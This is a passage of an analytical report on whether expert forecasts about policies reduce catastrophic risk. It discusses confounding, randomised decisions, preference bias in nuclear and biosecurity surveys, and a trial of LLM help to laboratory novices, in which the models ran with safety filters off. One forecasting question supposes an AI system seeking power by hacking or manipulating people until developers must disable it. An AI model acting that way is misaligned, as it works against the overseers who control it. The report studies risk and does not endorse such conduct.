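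Dynomight then described a harder version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes, on a 2 the organiser reveals coin B, and on anything else trading continues. The market is as likely to close before the reveal as after it. If coin B leads until the reveal, the organiser flips it in 79.5% of cases (the 50% with no reveal, plus 59% of the other 50%). It lands heads in 59% of all cases, so a contract on coin B is worth 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or 74 cents. That beats coin A's 60 cents, so the organiser flips the worse coin whenever the market closes before the reveal.

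Soares's reply doesn't answer this version, because a contract bought for 70 cents is worth 74 cents even to the trader who put coin B in the lead. The mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but it could lower it much more, since by the same arithmetic coin B would lead as long as its chance of landing heads was above about 43%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He says the problem arises when information arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides, and he advises avoiding that sequence. If the date of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a market just before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

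The Manifold newsletter calls the experiment an artificial edge case and compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real problem for democracies but not a reason to give up on them. It objects that traders never know the odds so exactly, that real options don't come with a scheduled reveal, and that few people would let one market decide automatically. It also describes a rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold's users chose their moves by futarchy and won 4–3, though its author doesn't consider this a meaningful test.

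The objection about the scheduled reveal is weak when applied to surveys of AI risk, because legislators can learn something new between a survey and a vote without anyone scheduling it. Hanson and Dynomight both accept that such information makes conditional forecasts differ from causal ones, and they disagree mainly about how easily a careful designer can keep it out. Dynomight even wants more conditional markets, provided that people treat them as sceptically as observational statistics. A survey about laws that governments may pass years later has the sequence Hanson warns against, so even Hanson's more optimistic view counts against reading the answers as causal.

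### Letting chance decide

If a coin flip decides whether the screening law takes effect, forecasters learn nothing about hidden dangers or the quality of government from the result of the flip. In the hidden-danger example, the honest forecasts become 0.55% with the law and 1.1% without it. These are also the causal risks, so a forecaster can give the causal answer and still score well.

One coin flip is enough, as long as the forecasters believe the government will abide by it. A clinical trial needs many patients because the researchers are measuring the effect. Here the forecasters estimate the effect, and the coin flip only changes which answer they can honestly give.

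Forecasts would be useless to a government that made every decision by coin flip, so designers randomise only a small share of decisions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson quotes his earlier suggestion of rolling two dice. If both show a one, which has a 1-in-36 chance, a coin flip determines the decision. Otherwise the decision-maker chooses as usual. People then look only at prices for the case where both dice show a one.

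Chen, Kash and colleagues propose another approach in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The organiser gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides each score by the chance of the action that was chosen. The score for an action with a 1% chance is therefore multiplied by 100 when that action is chosen, so on average forecasters earn what they would if the organiser could score every prediction. The drawback is the size of these rare payments. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that an organiser can make bad choices as rare as it likes, but only by accepting erratic rewards and large worst-case losses. These designs also assume that forecasters don't care which action is chosen, an assumption that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out in earlier work. An AI company's staff would have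 trouble meeting that assumption if the question was about a rule for their own models.

Refunds also discourage traders. According to the Manifold newsletter, someone who can earn 4% in a savings account has little reason to correct a price when half of these bets end in a refund. With Hanson's dice, a bet on the risk under the law would end in a refund 71 times out of 72.

Hanson's less harmful proposal is to reject at random about 5% of the policies the system would otherwise have adopted, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a policy. One reader asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random. The hidden-danger example suggests that they would. If the law is rejected at random in 5% of the cases where Congress would have passed it, the forecast for a world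 without the law rises only from 0.56% to 0.61%, because Congress itself refused the law in nearly all of those futures.

If the bets count only in futures where the law is randomly rejected, the forecast is 1.64%. Congress wanted the law in all of those futures, so they are a fair comparison for the futures in which it got the law, where the risk is 0.82%. The ratio is 0.5, which is correct.

In the futures where Congress wants the law, the law lowers the yearly risk by 0.82 percentage points, which averts at least 820 expected deaths. A 5% chance of discarding it therefore adds at least 41 expected deaths for every year the law would have been in force. A legislator would have to convince voters that better forecasts justify those expected deaths. Congress could also pass the law again the next day, and forecasters who expected this would stop treating the rejection as real.

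Decisions about national AI policy are also hard to randomize because they are few and large. A city can toss a coin for each of a hundred small grants and lose little on any of them, but a country decides only once or twice whether to require closed weights. Smaller decisions are easier to randomize. A regulator could choose at random which DNA companies to inspect first, and an AI company could give a new filter to a random half of its users. These trials would measure how many dangerous orders or requests get through, which is a step toward an epidemic, but not how often an epidemic follows.

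When a vote is close, chance can settle a national decision without anyone arranging it. Hanson has also proposed markets that count only if an election is close. A survey could ask for the risk if the screening bill passes by three votes or fewer, and if it fails by three or fewer. Futures where it narrowly passes and futures where it narrowly fails should be much alike up to the vote, since a few absences could change the result. The close vote plays the same role as the cancelled flight in the rewritten screening question, but a real close vote would let someone score one of the answers. Most votes aren't that close, so the organiser would usually have to void both answers.

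### Questions that nobody can score

Some forecasters also object to causal questions because nobody can score the answers. A question that holds everything but the law equal describes a world nobody will observe, because if the law passes, the political pressure behind it will be there too. These forecasters doubt that answering such a question counts as forecasting.

Superforecasters earned their records on questions where they scored better by using every clue, including clues about why something happened. Ignoring such clues is a different skill, and their records are little evidence of whether they have it. A researcher can therefore ask a question that someone will be able to check, and get P(Y|M), or ask about the law's effect, and have to take the answer on trust. Paying people to match a panel's median doesn't help, because the panel may share the same mistake.

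The conflict is less severe when a law's adoption would reveal little about the underlying risk. If forecasters think that whether a bill passes depends mostly on the Senate's timetable, P(Y|M) and P(Y|do(M)) will be nearly equal, and a forecaster's score on one is some evidence of their accuracy on the other. A survey could ask each respondent for both numbers, though FRI's biological survey asked for only one. A large difference between the two would mean that the causal answer depends heavily on how well the respondent separated the law from the reasons for passing it.

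Another option is to break the causal question into scorable parts, a method Astral Codex Ten described for AI forecasters. In the hidden-danger example, forecasters would estimate the chance that the danger is present, then the risk with and without the law if it is present and if it is absent. Weighting the risks by the chance of each case gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55% with the law, and 1.1% without it. Each part describes a future that could happen, so an organiser could check it as long as the truth about the danger eventually came out.

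*Prediction Markets are Confounded* calls this method impractical for markets, partly because traders may disagree about which factors matter, and expert opinion about them may change before the bets settle. Nobody's list would include a factor like a secret group making a virus.

### When correlation is the right answer

A legislator needs the causal effect because the legislator can change the law, but the correlation may be more useful to someone who can't. In the hidden-danger example, a hospital director might have to decide how many ventilators to buy. Before the vote, the director should put the risk of an epidemic at 0.69%. If the law passes, the director should raise the estimate to 0.82% and probably buy more ventilators. The law itself makes an epidemic less likely, but its passage is evidence of the hidden danger.

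*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used conditional forecasts to look for warning signs of this kind. The FRI team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each which events would greatly change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. The events form a tree, in which each branch shows how much more or less likely extinction is if the event happens. The researchers wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast.

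McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. An event counts for little if it would change the forecast enormously but almost certainly won't happen. Take a forecaster who puts a catastrophe at 1%. An event with a 10% chance that would raise the forecast to 5% moves it by 0.8 percentage points on average, counting the small fall if the event doesn't happen. An event with a 0.1% chance that would raise it to 50% moves it by only about 0.1 points. (This is a simplified version of the measure.)

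The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. On average, the superforecasters expected its answer to resolve 6.34% of their uncertainty about extinction. The figure for the best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms was 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

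None of this requires the warning signs to cause anything. McCaslin and colleagues say they didn't limit the trees to causal links or ask the experts whether their links were causal. One of their questions resolves as "yes" if developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has sought power, for example by hacking or manipulating people. A government could prevent a "yes" by forbidding developers to disable or destroy such systems, but that would do little to make anyone safer. The event is a useful warning because of what it would reveal about AI systems.

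The study was small, and forecasters spent a minute or less on some of the forecasts. The measure also relies on forecasters knowing how much they would change their minds. There is reason to doubt that they know this, since the median forecast in FRI's later survey hadn't risen after AI passed the virology test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they expected.

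Their plan for forecasting research starts with the search for informative questions and leaves forecasts of which policies would most reduce the risk for later. The two steps can use almost identical wording, so a reader could easily mistake the results of one for the other. One of the popular questions in the comparison, about restrictions on computing power, scored only 0.13%. It could score that low even if the superforecasters thought restrictions would help. They may have thought restrictions unlikely, or expected governments to adopt them only in a dangerous world. If the screening law in the hidden-danger example cut the risk by about 66% instead of 50%, the honest forecasts with and without it would both be 0.56%. News of its passage would then have no value as a warning, even though the law greatly reduced the risk.

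## The case that the answers restate policy preferences

Suppose a biologist has campaigned for years for mandatory DNA screening, and a researcher asks how much such a law would reduce the risk of an epidemic. Nobody will be able to check the answer. The biologist knows that if the survey's median is a two-thirds reduction, supporters of the law will quote it to Congress. People also tend to believe that measures they like do a lot of good. A sceptic would therefore expect the biologist's estimate to reflect mainly how much the biologist wants the law.

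If most respondents answer this way, the gap between the two forecasts is a policy preference expressed as a percentage. This would be worse for the legislator than confounding. A forecast that reflects correlation can still help a hospital director decide how many ventilators to buy, but a restated preference contains no information about epidemics.

### How a preference gets into a number

In the simplest mechanism, forecasters sincerely judge a policy's effects by how much they like the policy. Psychologists call this habit the "affect heuristic". In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that a technology had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, although they had read nothing about its risks. The tendency to see high benefits and low risks together was stronger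 when people had to answer quickly. A biologist who likes the screening law could overrate it in the same way and believe the result, so asking for honesty wouldn't help, but allowing more time might. The median participant in FRI's nuclear survey wrote around 4,200 words of explanation, which suggests these weren't snap judgements, though people can also spend a long time defending a conclusion they reached at once.

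Other respondents may exaggerate on purpose. A campaigner who expects the law to cut the risk by 10% can write 50%. FRI reports medians, which limits how far a few campaigners can shift the result. With 46 experts, the median is the midpoint between the 23rd and 24th lowest answers. If five experts who would have answered above the median write zero instead, it moves to the midpoint between what would have been the 18th and 19th lowest answers. Exaggerating wildly shifts the median little more than exaggerating mildly. But if most of the panel wants the same law and exaggerates to support it, the median will be exaggerated too.

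In the wider debate about AI and biological weapons, some opponents of limits on open-weight models argue that people who already wanted those limits took up biological risk as a justification. They add that a lack of laboratory know-how may not be what stops attackers. If the hardest step is testing how well a new pathogen spreads, for example, a chatbot that explains laboratory procedures would not help them much. The reply is that AI can raise the risk without removing the hardest step, because it makes other steps easier and so lets more people attempt an attack.

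That reply doesn't address the accusation about motives, but the accusation would prove little even if it were true of some people. Someone convinced that AI helps terrorists has a good reason to want closed weights, so the worry may have come before the wish to restrict. The dispute matters for FRI's biological survey because the longer description of its safeguards includes closed weights. A respondent who wanted that restriction could support it both by raising the forecast for a world where AI helps amateurs and by lowering the forecast for the same world with safeguards. An opponent could say that AI adds almost no risk, leaving almost no risk for the safeguards to remove.

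Even respondents with no opinion about a policy may feel pressure to forecast an effect. A researcher who spends a page describing a measure implies that it is worth considering, and "no effect" can look like a lazy answer. In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues also claimed benefits outright in some descriptions. They told participants that a US liaison office in North Korea would show a commitment to diplomacy, "helping to build trust and reduce tensions on the Korean Peninsula", so anyone who disagreed had to contradict the question. Their descriptions of changes to low-yield nuclear weapons were more balanced and included arguments from both critics and advocates.

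The answers hint that participants may have been restating their policy preferences. For five of the six general policies, no expert or superforecaster in the analysis thought the policy would raise the risk. Yet in the earlier round about events, roughly 15% of participants said an accidental nuclear explosion would lower the risk, since it might frighten governments into acting. If some participants could see a benefit in an accidental nuclear explosion, we might expect at least one to say that a treaty would raise the risk. But some participants said that ending the president's sole authority to launch would be dangerous, so the format didn't prevent people from predicting harm. The other five policies may simply be unlikely to cause harm.

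Finally, preferences can enter before anyone answers, when the designers choose the policies. Williams and colleagues drew theirs partly from proposals by organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, and looked for experts on those two organisations' websites. They acknowledge their list leaned "dove"-ish, meaning it favoured reducing nuclear forces over strengthening them. Some experts believe stronger arsenals prevent war by deterring attack. A one-sided list can mislead readers even if every answer is unbiased. If the best hawkish policy would cut the risk by 40%, readers won't learn that from a survey that left it out.

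### Rankings beside effects

The nuclear survey can be used to test the suspicion because participants also ranked nine policies, including the six in the table, by how much they wanted governments to implement them. An average rank of 1 would mean that every participant wanted that policy most.

| Policy | Average rank, experts | Relative risk, experts | Average rank, superforecasters | Relative risk, superforecasters |
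|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 3.3 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| Failsafe reviews | 3.8 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 0.90 |
| Test ban treaty | 4.3 | 0.90 | 4.7 | 0.95 |
| AI risk assessment | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.7 | 0.93 |
| Fissile material treaty | 5.2 | 0.91 | 4.9 | 0.97 |
| End of the president's sole launch authority | 6.7 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.97 |

Both groups ranked the policies in largely the same order by how much they wanted them and by how effective they thought they were. The network came first on both counts, and the failsafe reviews came next. Among superforecasters, the two rankings match as closely as the ties allow.

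The sceptic predicts this agreement, but so would anyone else, because people who want to prevent nuclear war will want whatever they think prevents it. Both answers may also follow from a view about how wars start. Someone who thinks the main danger is a false alarm will expect the network to help a lot and will want governments to build it, without either opinion having caused the other.

The differences between the orders are more informative. The experts expected nearly the same effect from the AI risk assessment as from the failsafe reviews. For both, the median was 0.80, 78% expected some reduction in risk, and the middle half of the answers covered almost the same range (0.60 to 0.96 for the AI risk assessment, 0.61 to 0.94 for the reviews). But half of the experts put the reviews among their top three, and only 39% put the AI risk assessment there. The test ban also ranked slightly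 above the AI risk assessment, although fewer experts (61%) thought it would reduce the risk of catastrophe at all. They presumably wanted it for other reasons, perhaps because it might make smaller conflicts less likely.

The policy on presidential authority shows an even larger difference. Its median effect among experts equals the test ban's, but its average rank is more than two places lower. The 8% of experts who thought it would increase the risk explain a small part of the gap, since people who think a policy is dangerous will rank it low. If all eight or so of them had moved it from sixth place to ninth, the average over 109 experts would have changed by only about 0.2 places. More experts also expected a large benefit from the test ban. A quarter gave it a relative risk of 0.67 or less, compared with 0.75 or less for the change to presidential authority, but that difference also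 seems too small to explain two places.

The experts' rankings also changed when Williams and colleagues asked them where $500 million of campaign funding should go, taking into account each policy's effect, its chance of adoption and how much the money would help. The AI policy rose from an average rank of 4.6 to 3.6, close behind the failsafe reviews, while the test ban fell from 4.3 to 4.7. The experts also gave the AI policy the best chance of adoption, so its rise doesn't depend on effect alone. Still, they could evidently distinguish between wanting a policy and thinking it a good use of money.

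So these answers don't fit the strong claim that a relative risk is only a policy preference in another form. A milder version could still be true. If experts like all six policies and exaggerate each one's effect by a similar amount, the order of the effects will stay the same, and comparing it with the rankings won't reveal the exaggeration. For example, if the true relative risks were 0.90 for the network and 0.95 for the failsafe reviews, and enthusiasm lowered both by 0.15, the survey results would be 0.75 and 0.80. The order would be right, but the reported reduction in risk would be 2.5 times the true one for the network and four times the true one for the reviews.

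The table also compares group averages, which can hide how individuals answered. For example, the experts who most wanted the test ban may have given it 0.7 while everyone else gave it 1. The group's rank and median would then both look moderate, even though preference and expected effect were perfectly correlated across individuals. FRI has each participant's rankings and effects, so it could check whether the people who rank a policy higher than their colleagues also expect more from it.

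### Who expects the most from policies

If enthusiasm for a policy inflates the answers, the people with the most reason to be enthusiastic should forecast the largest effects. Williams and colleagues looked at several such groups, using each participant's average relative risk for five of the general policies.

Experts' forecasts did not clearly differ by employer. Those at advocacy organisations tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe than others, and those in government lower ones, but these differences could be due to chance. Estimates of policies' effects showed no trend across types of organisation. This counts against the idea that experts were deliberately advocating policies, since people paid to promote arms control would be the most likely to exaggerate what it achieves. But the groups were small, many experts belonged to more than one type of organisation, and an academic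 can care about a treaty as much as a campaigner does.

The comparison by opinion is more direct. Experts who wanted to push for total nuclear disarmament now had a median average of 0.78. Those who thought total disarmament should not be an ultimate goal had a median of 0.70, so they expected slightly more from the policies, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Among superforecasters, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.91. Supporters of disarmament did not expect more from arms control, as they should have if sympathy for disarmament led people to inflate its benefits.

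This result would be stronger if it covered each policy separately. The fissile material treaty is a step towards disarmament, whereas failsafe reviews make an existing arsenal safer to keep. Supporters of disarmament might exaggerate the effect of the treaty, and opponents might exaggerate the effect of the reviews, so that the average over five policies would look the same in both groups. The rankings support this a little, because experts who favoured disarmament ranked the failsafe reviews 4.4 on average and those who rejected it ranked them 3.8, though the difference could be chance.

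More experienced experts expected smaller effects from the policies. They may have learned over their careers that treaties achieve less than people hope. They have also spent more years working on particular proposals, so if commitment to a policy inflated the forecasts, they should have expected larger effects. The sceptic could reply that newcomers often join a field because they believe in its cause, and 40% of the experts were under 35. On that view, younger experts forecast larger effects because of enthusiasm that later fades. The correlation can't show which explanation is right.

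Superforecasters also expected less from the policies than experts did. Few superforecasters have a career that depends on arms control, so some of the gap could come from the experts' professional enthusiasm. The median superforecaster said that a deliberate nuclear detonation before 2030 would multiply the risk by 6.7, while the median expert said about 4. The experts' forecasts started higher and had less room to multiply, but the comparison still suggests that superforecasters had specific doubts about policies rather than a general caution about change. They may have known less about how the policies would work, in which case the experts' figures are better.

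The few hawkish proposals produced the sharpest disagreement. If the United States gave low-yield nuclear weapons a larger role, the median forecast among 15 experts was a 25% increase in risk. The median among nine superforecasters was no change, with a third expecting an increase and a third a decrease. If the United States gave these weapons a smaller role, the median was a 6% decrease among 16 experts and a 5% increase among eight superforecasters. The experts' answers were more dovish on both proposals. Groups this small can't show whether that came from knowledge or from sympathy with dovish policies, but FRI would learn more from a list with as many hawkish proposals as dovish ones.

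At the end of the survey, Williams and colleagues asked participants what other policies they would have liked to see. Of the 168 suggestions, 25 were about reducing or restricting arsenals and 16 were about banning some or all nuclear weapons. Only a few people proposed a larger US stockpile or more missile defences. The survey's policies therefore seem to have matched the panel's outlook, so including more hawkish policies without recruiting more hawks might mostly add policies that the panel dislikes.

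### The same idea as an event and as a policy

Some events in the survey's first round resemble policies in the second. If calling something a policy makes people feel that it ought to help, the policy version should have a larger estimated effect. The table gives the experts' median relative risks, with the number of experts in brackets.

| First round, as an event | Relative risk | Second round, as a policy | Relative risk |
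|---|---|---|---|
| The US has a no-first-use policy | 1.0 (78) | The US adopts a no-first-use policy | 1.0 (9) |
| US–China summit | 1.0 (37) | Regular high-level US–China talks on nuclear issues | 0.75 (9) |
| Summit between North Korea and the US or South Korea | 1.0 (49) | Regular informal talks between the US and North Korea | 0.80 (15) |
| India–Pakistan summit | 1.0 (42) | Regular India–Pakistan exchange of nuclear and military information | 0.80 (23) |

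A no-first-use policy is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. It is the closest match in the table, and the experts' median answer was the same both times, as was the range of the middle half of their answers, 0.9 to 1.0. The superforecasters' median fell from 1.0 to 0.90, but only four of them answered the second version, and one of those thought the policy would increase the risk.

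The other three rows seem to support the sceptic more strongly. The experts thought that a meeting of leaders would change nothing and that regular talks between officials would cut the risk by a fifth or a quarter. The instructions should have produced the opposite pattern, because only first-round participants could count a meeting as a sign of better relations.

One explanation is that experts already expected the summits. This may apply to China, where the median expert gave a 70% chance of a summit by 2030. If a summit cut the risk by 25% compared with no summit, the risk given a summit would be only about 9% below the baseline, because the baseline would already include most of the benefit. The explanation doesn't apply to North Korea, where the chance was 20%. A summit that cut the risk by 20% would leave it about 17% below the baseline, but the median expert reported no change.

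A better explanation is that the policies, as described, guarantee more than the events do. A summit can take place without achieving anything. For the US–China talks, the survey specified that they would happen every six or twelve months and that both governments would carry out the actions they had agreed. Respondents should expect a larger effect from a policy that is assumed to succeed than from a meeting whose result is unknown. If so, the extra 25% comes from the mitigation condition rather than from the respondents' preferences.

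The people answering also differed. In the first round, participants answered questions on one region they chose and one assigned at random. In the second, they answered only on a region they chose, so the nine experts who answered on US–China talks had all chosen that subject. They gave the talks an average rank of 3.4 out of nine, close to the whole expert group's rank for the communications network. They may have known more about the talks or liked them more, but nine people are too few to tell.

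### Economists' values and estimates

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading research universities. The economists gave their opinions of policy proposals and their best estimates of economic quantities, with a 95% confidence interval for each estimate. They also answered questions about their values, such as how to weigh efficiency against equality and how much responsibility belongs to individuals rather than society. Their policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

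Two economists could agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and still disagree about whether to raise it. One might support the increase because the workers who keep their jobs would earn more, while the other might oppose it because some workers would lose theirs.

Although this shows experts choosing policies by their values, it seems to weaken the sceptic's case. If the economists had adjusted their estimates to fit the policies they wanted, the estimates would have followed their policy positions closely. Fuchs and colleagues found a weaker relationship, which suggests that many economists held a position without adjusting their estimates to match it. The experts in the nuclear survey who wanted the test ban more than the AI policy, but expected less from the ban, seem to have done something similar.

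The comparison is only partly reassuring for forecasts of catastrophe. An economist who gives an absurd estimate of a well-studied quantity can expect colleagues to notice, because published studies limit what is plausible, but there are no such studies of how DNA screening affects epidemics. The forecasts also bear more directly on whether to support a policy. A tax's effect on hours worked is one of many considerations in deciding whether to support the tax, but someone who wants a screening law only to prevent epidemics would have no case for it if they admitted that it has little effect.

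*Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1997), an earlier version of the study, reported that the economists were too confident. Their estimates differed by more than their confidence intervals would justify. However, economists whose estimates were further from the median tended to give wider intervals. Someone exaggerating to promote a policy would have little reason to express doubt, so this pattern fits sincere disagreement better than advocacy. Researchers who study catastrophic risk could look for the same pattern by asking for a range around each relative risk.

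The economists' answers also suggest that legislators should not treat support for a law simply as a forecast of how well it will work. The signatories of the June 2026 open letter in favour of mandatory DNA screening want a law, but if they resemble the economists, their support may depend as much on how they value safety against cost and commercial freedom as on how many epidemics they expect the law to prevent. A question about relative risk has its faults, but it can at least elicit an estimate of the law's effect, which legislators can't supply from their own values.

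### Separating preference from belief

A researcher could test for the affect heuristic by changing how much people want a measure without changing what it does. Every respondent would read about the same screening law, with the same inspections and fines. A random half would also read that a patent on the screening software makes the law cost $5 billion a year, and the other half would read that the software is free. The price should affect how much people want the law, but it gives them no reason to change their estimate of how many attackers the law would stop. If those who read about the expensive version expect a smaller reduction in risk, their preferences are influencing their forecasts, and the difference between the two groups is a rough estimate of how much.

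This experiment would need a large panel. If answers varied as much as the experts' answers about the communications network did, a rough calculation suggests that with 96 experts split into two groups, the experiment would reliably detect only shifts of about a quarter or more, for example from 0.75 to 0.58. The researcher could get more data from the same people by asking each of them about several measures and varying each price separately.

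The survey could also include measures that most of the panel would hate but that might well work, such as a law requiring AI companies to send the police every conversation about growing viruses. Most biologists would probably oppose it because it would expose their own work to the police, but it would presumably catch some attackers. Respondents who oppose the law but say it would cut the risk by a third are separating whether a measure would work from whether they want it. If nearly everyone who opposes the law also says it would achieve nothing, the researcher should be more suspicious of the large effects those respondents give to measures they favour.

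Testing whether the question itself pressures participants toward certain answers would take a different experiment. FRI could describe regular US–China talks in the same words to two random groups, telling one that the talks are a policy under consideration and the other that they happen. Both groups would be told to count only causal effects. A third group would read the policy version without its sentences about building trust and confidence. The content of the talks would stay the same, which would avoid the main weakness of comparing a summit with a series of talks. To make the list of policies less one-sided, FRI could let advocates of stronger arsenals choose half of the policies and write their descriptions, and could recruit enough participants who share their views.

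Deliberate exaggeration is harder to detect, because a careful advocate can guess the purpose of most of these experiments and answer accordingly. Researchers could make it easier to detect by including a few safeguards whose effects a trial is about to measure, without telling respondents which ones. Someone who exaggerates the effect of every measure they support would then be visibly wrong about some of them.

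## Can forecasters predict effects that have been measured?

Researchers can test forecasters by asking them to predict an effect that is about to be measured and comparing their answers with the result, even though nobody can check a forecast of how much a screening law would lower the risk of an epidemic. If panels do badly on such tests, they don't know what the effects are, and telling them to count only causal effects won't help much. A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 provided a test of this kind, on a subject close to that of FRI's biological survey.

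### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, wanted to know whether language models help untrained people do laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

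Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that biologists commonly use as a research tool. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

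Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seems to have helped a little with individual tasks and steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about a quarter.

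The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect when so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 150 people would have been enough to detect. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial did not test a safeguard, but the effect it measured, how much AI helps novices, is closely related to what a safeguard could achieve. A perfect filter that stopped novices from getting any help from AI would put the AI group in the same position as the internet group. So a forecaster who overestimates how much AI helps novices will also tend to overestimate how much such a filter achieves.

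### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, FRI asked the 77 forecasters in its later survey, only 17 of them virologists, to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
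| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected AI to help and expected more people to succeed than actually did. The trial designers' predictions were further from the result than the median forecaster's.

The forecasters were clearly wrong about the AI group. If the true success rate had been 27%, we would expect about 21 of the 77 people to finish, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would be less than half a percent. The forecast for the internet group was much closer, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven.

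The evidence against the forecast ratio is much weaker. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3. The trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. This matters for conditional forecasts of catastrophe because a relative risk is also a ratio. Forecasters can be badly wrong about how often something happens and still be roughly right about how much an intervention changes it, although this trial can't show that these forecasters were.

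The choice of measure also affects which group looks most accurate. The superforecasters came closest on both success rates and on the difference between them. But the virologists, who were furthest from the actual rates, came closest on the ratio. Their ratio of 1.3 also matches Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three core tasks. This may be a coincidence, since dividing one median by another doesn't give the typical virologist's ratio, but it is a reason not to conclude that virologists know least about what AI adds.

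The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) warns that comparisons between such small groups are noisy. None of the differences it tested was statistically significant, though the gap between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate came closest: it would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. When FRI redrew the panel at random many times, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the draws. The order is therefore fairly stable, but all the forecasts concern one trial in which success was rare, so any group that was generally pessimistic about novices would have done well.

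### Hands or advice

Forecasts about later years depend partly on why the success rate was low. Laboratory work relies in part on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and can't easily get from written instructions. If the novices failed because they lacked it, better chatbots may not help them much. The trial's evidence on this was mixed. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The other two core tasks were harder than expected.

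In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at how participants chose which pieces to assemble in the DNA task, a step that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly. But many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original figures suggest.

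The models had often given bad advice at this step, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. So at least part of the forecasters' error may have come from misjudging how good the models of mid-2025 were. The next generation of models could stop giving bad advice, but novices would still lack manual skill. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI will be unable to help novices in 2028, the year in FRI's epidemic question.

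As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and relies on the 2025 trial. The effect is much larger on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

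Some evidence from outside biology suggests that newer models help people more. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final performance in about 4.4 hours. This was also a task on a computer, so the result is weak evidence about what people can do at a laboratory bench.

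Trials like Active Site's are too slow to keep up with new models. One of the researchers on that trial reports in an essay for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The researcher proposes running such trials about every six months. That would also give forecasters a regular test on effects closely related to the ones this report is about.

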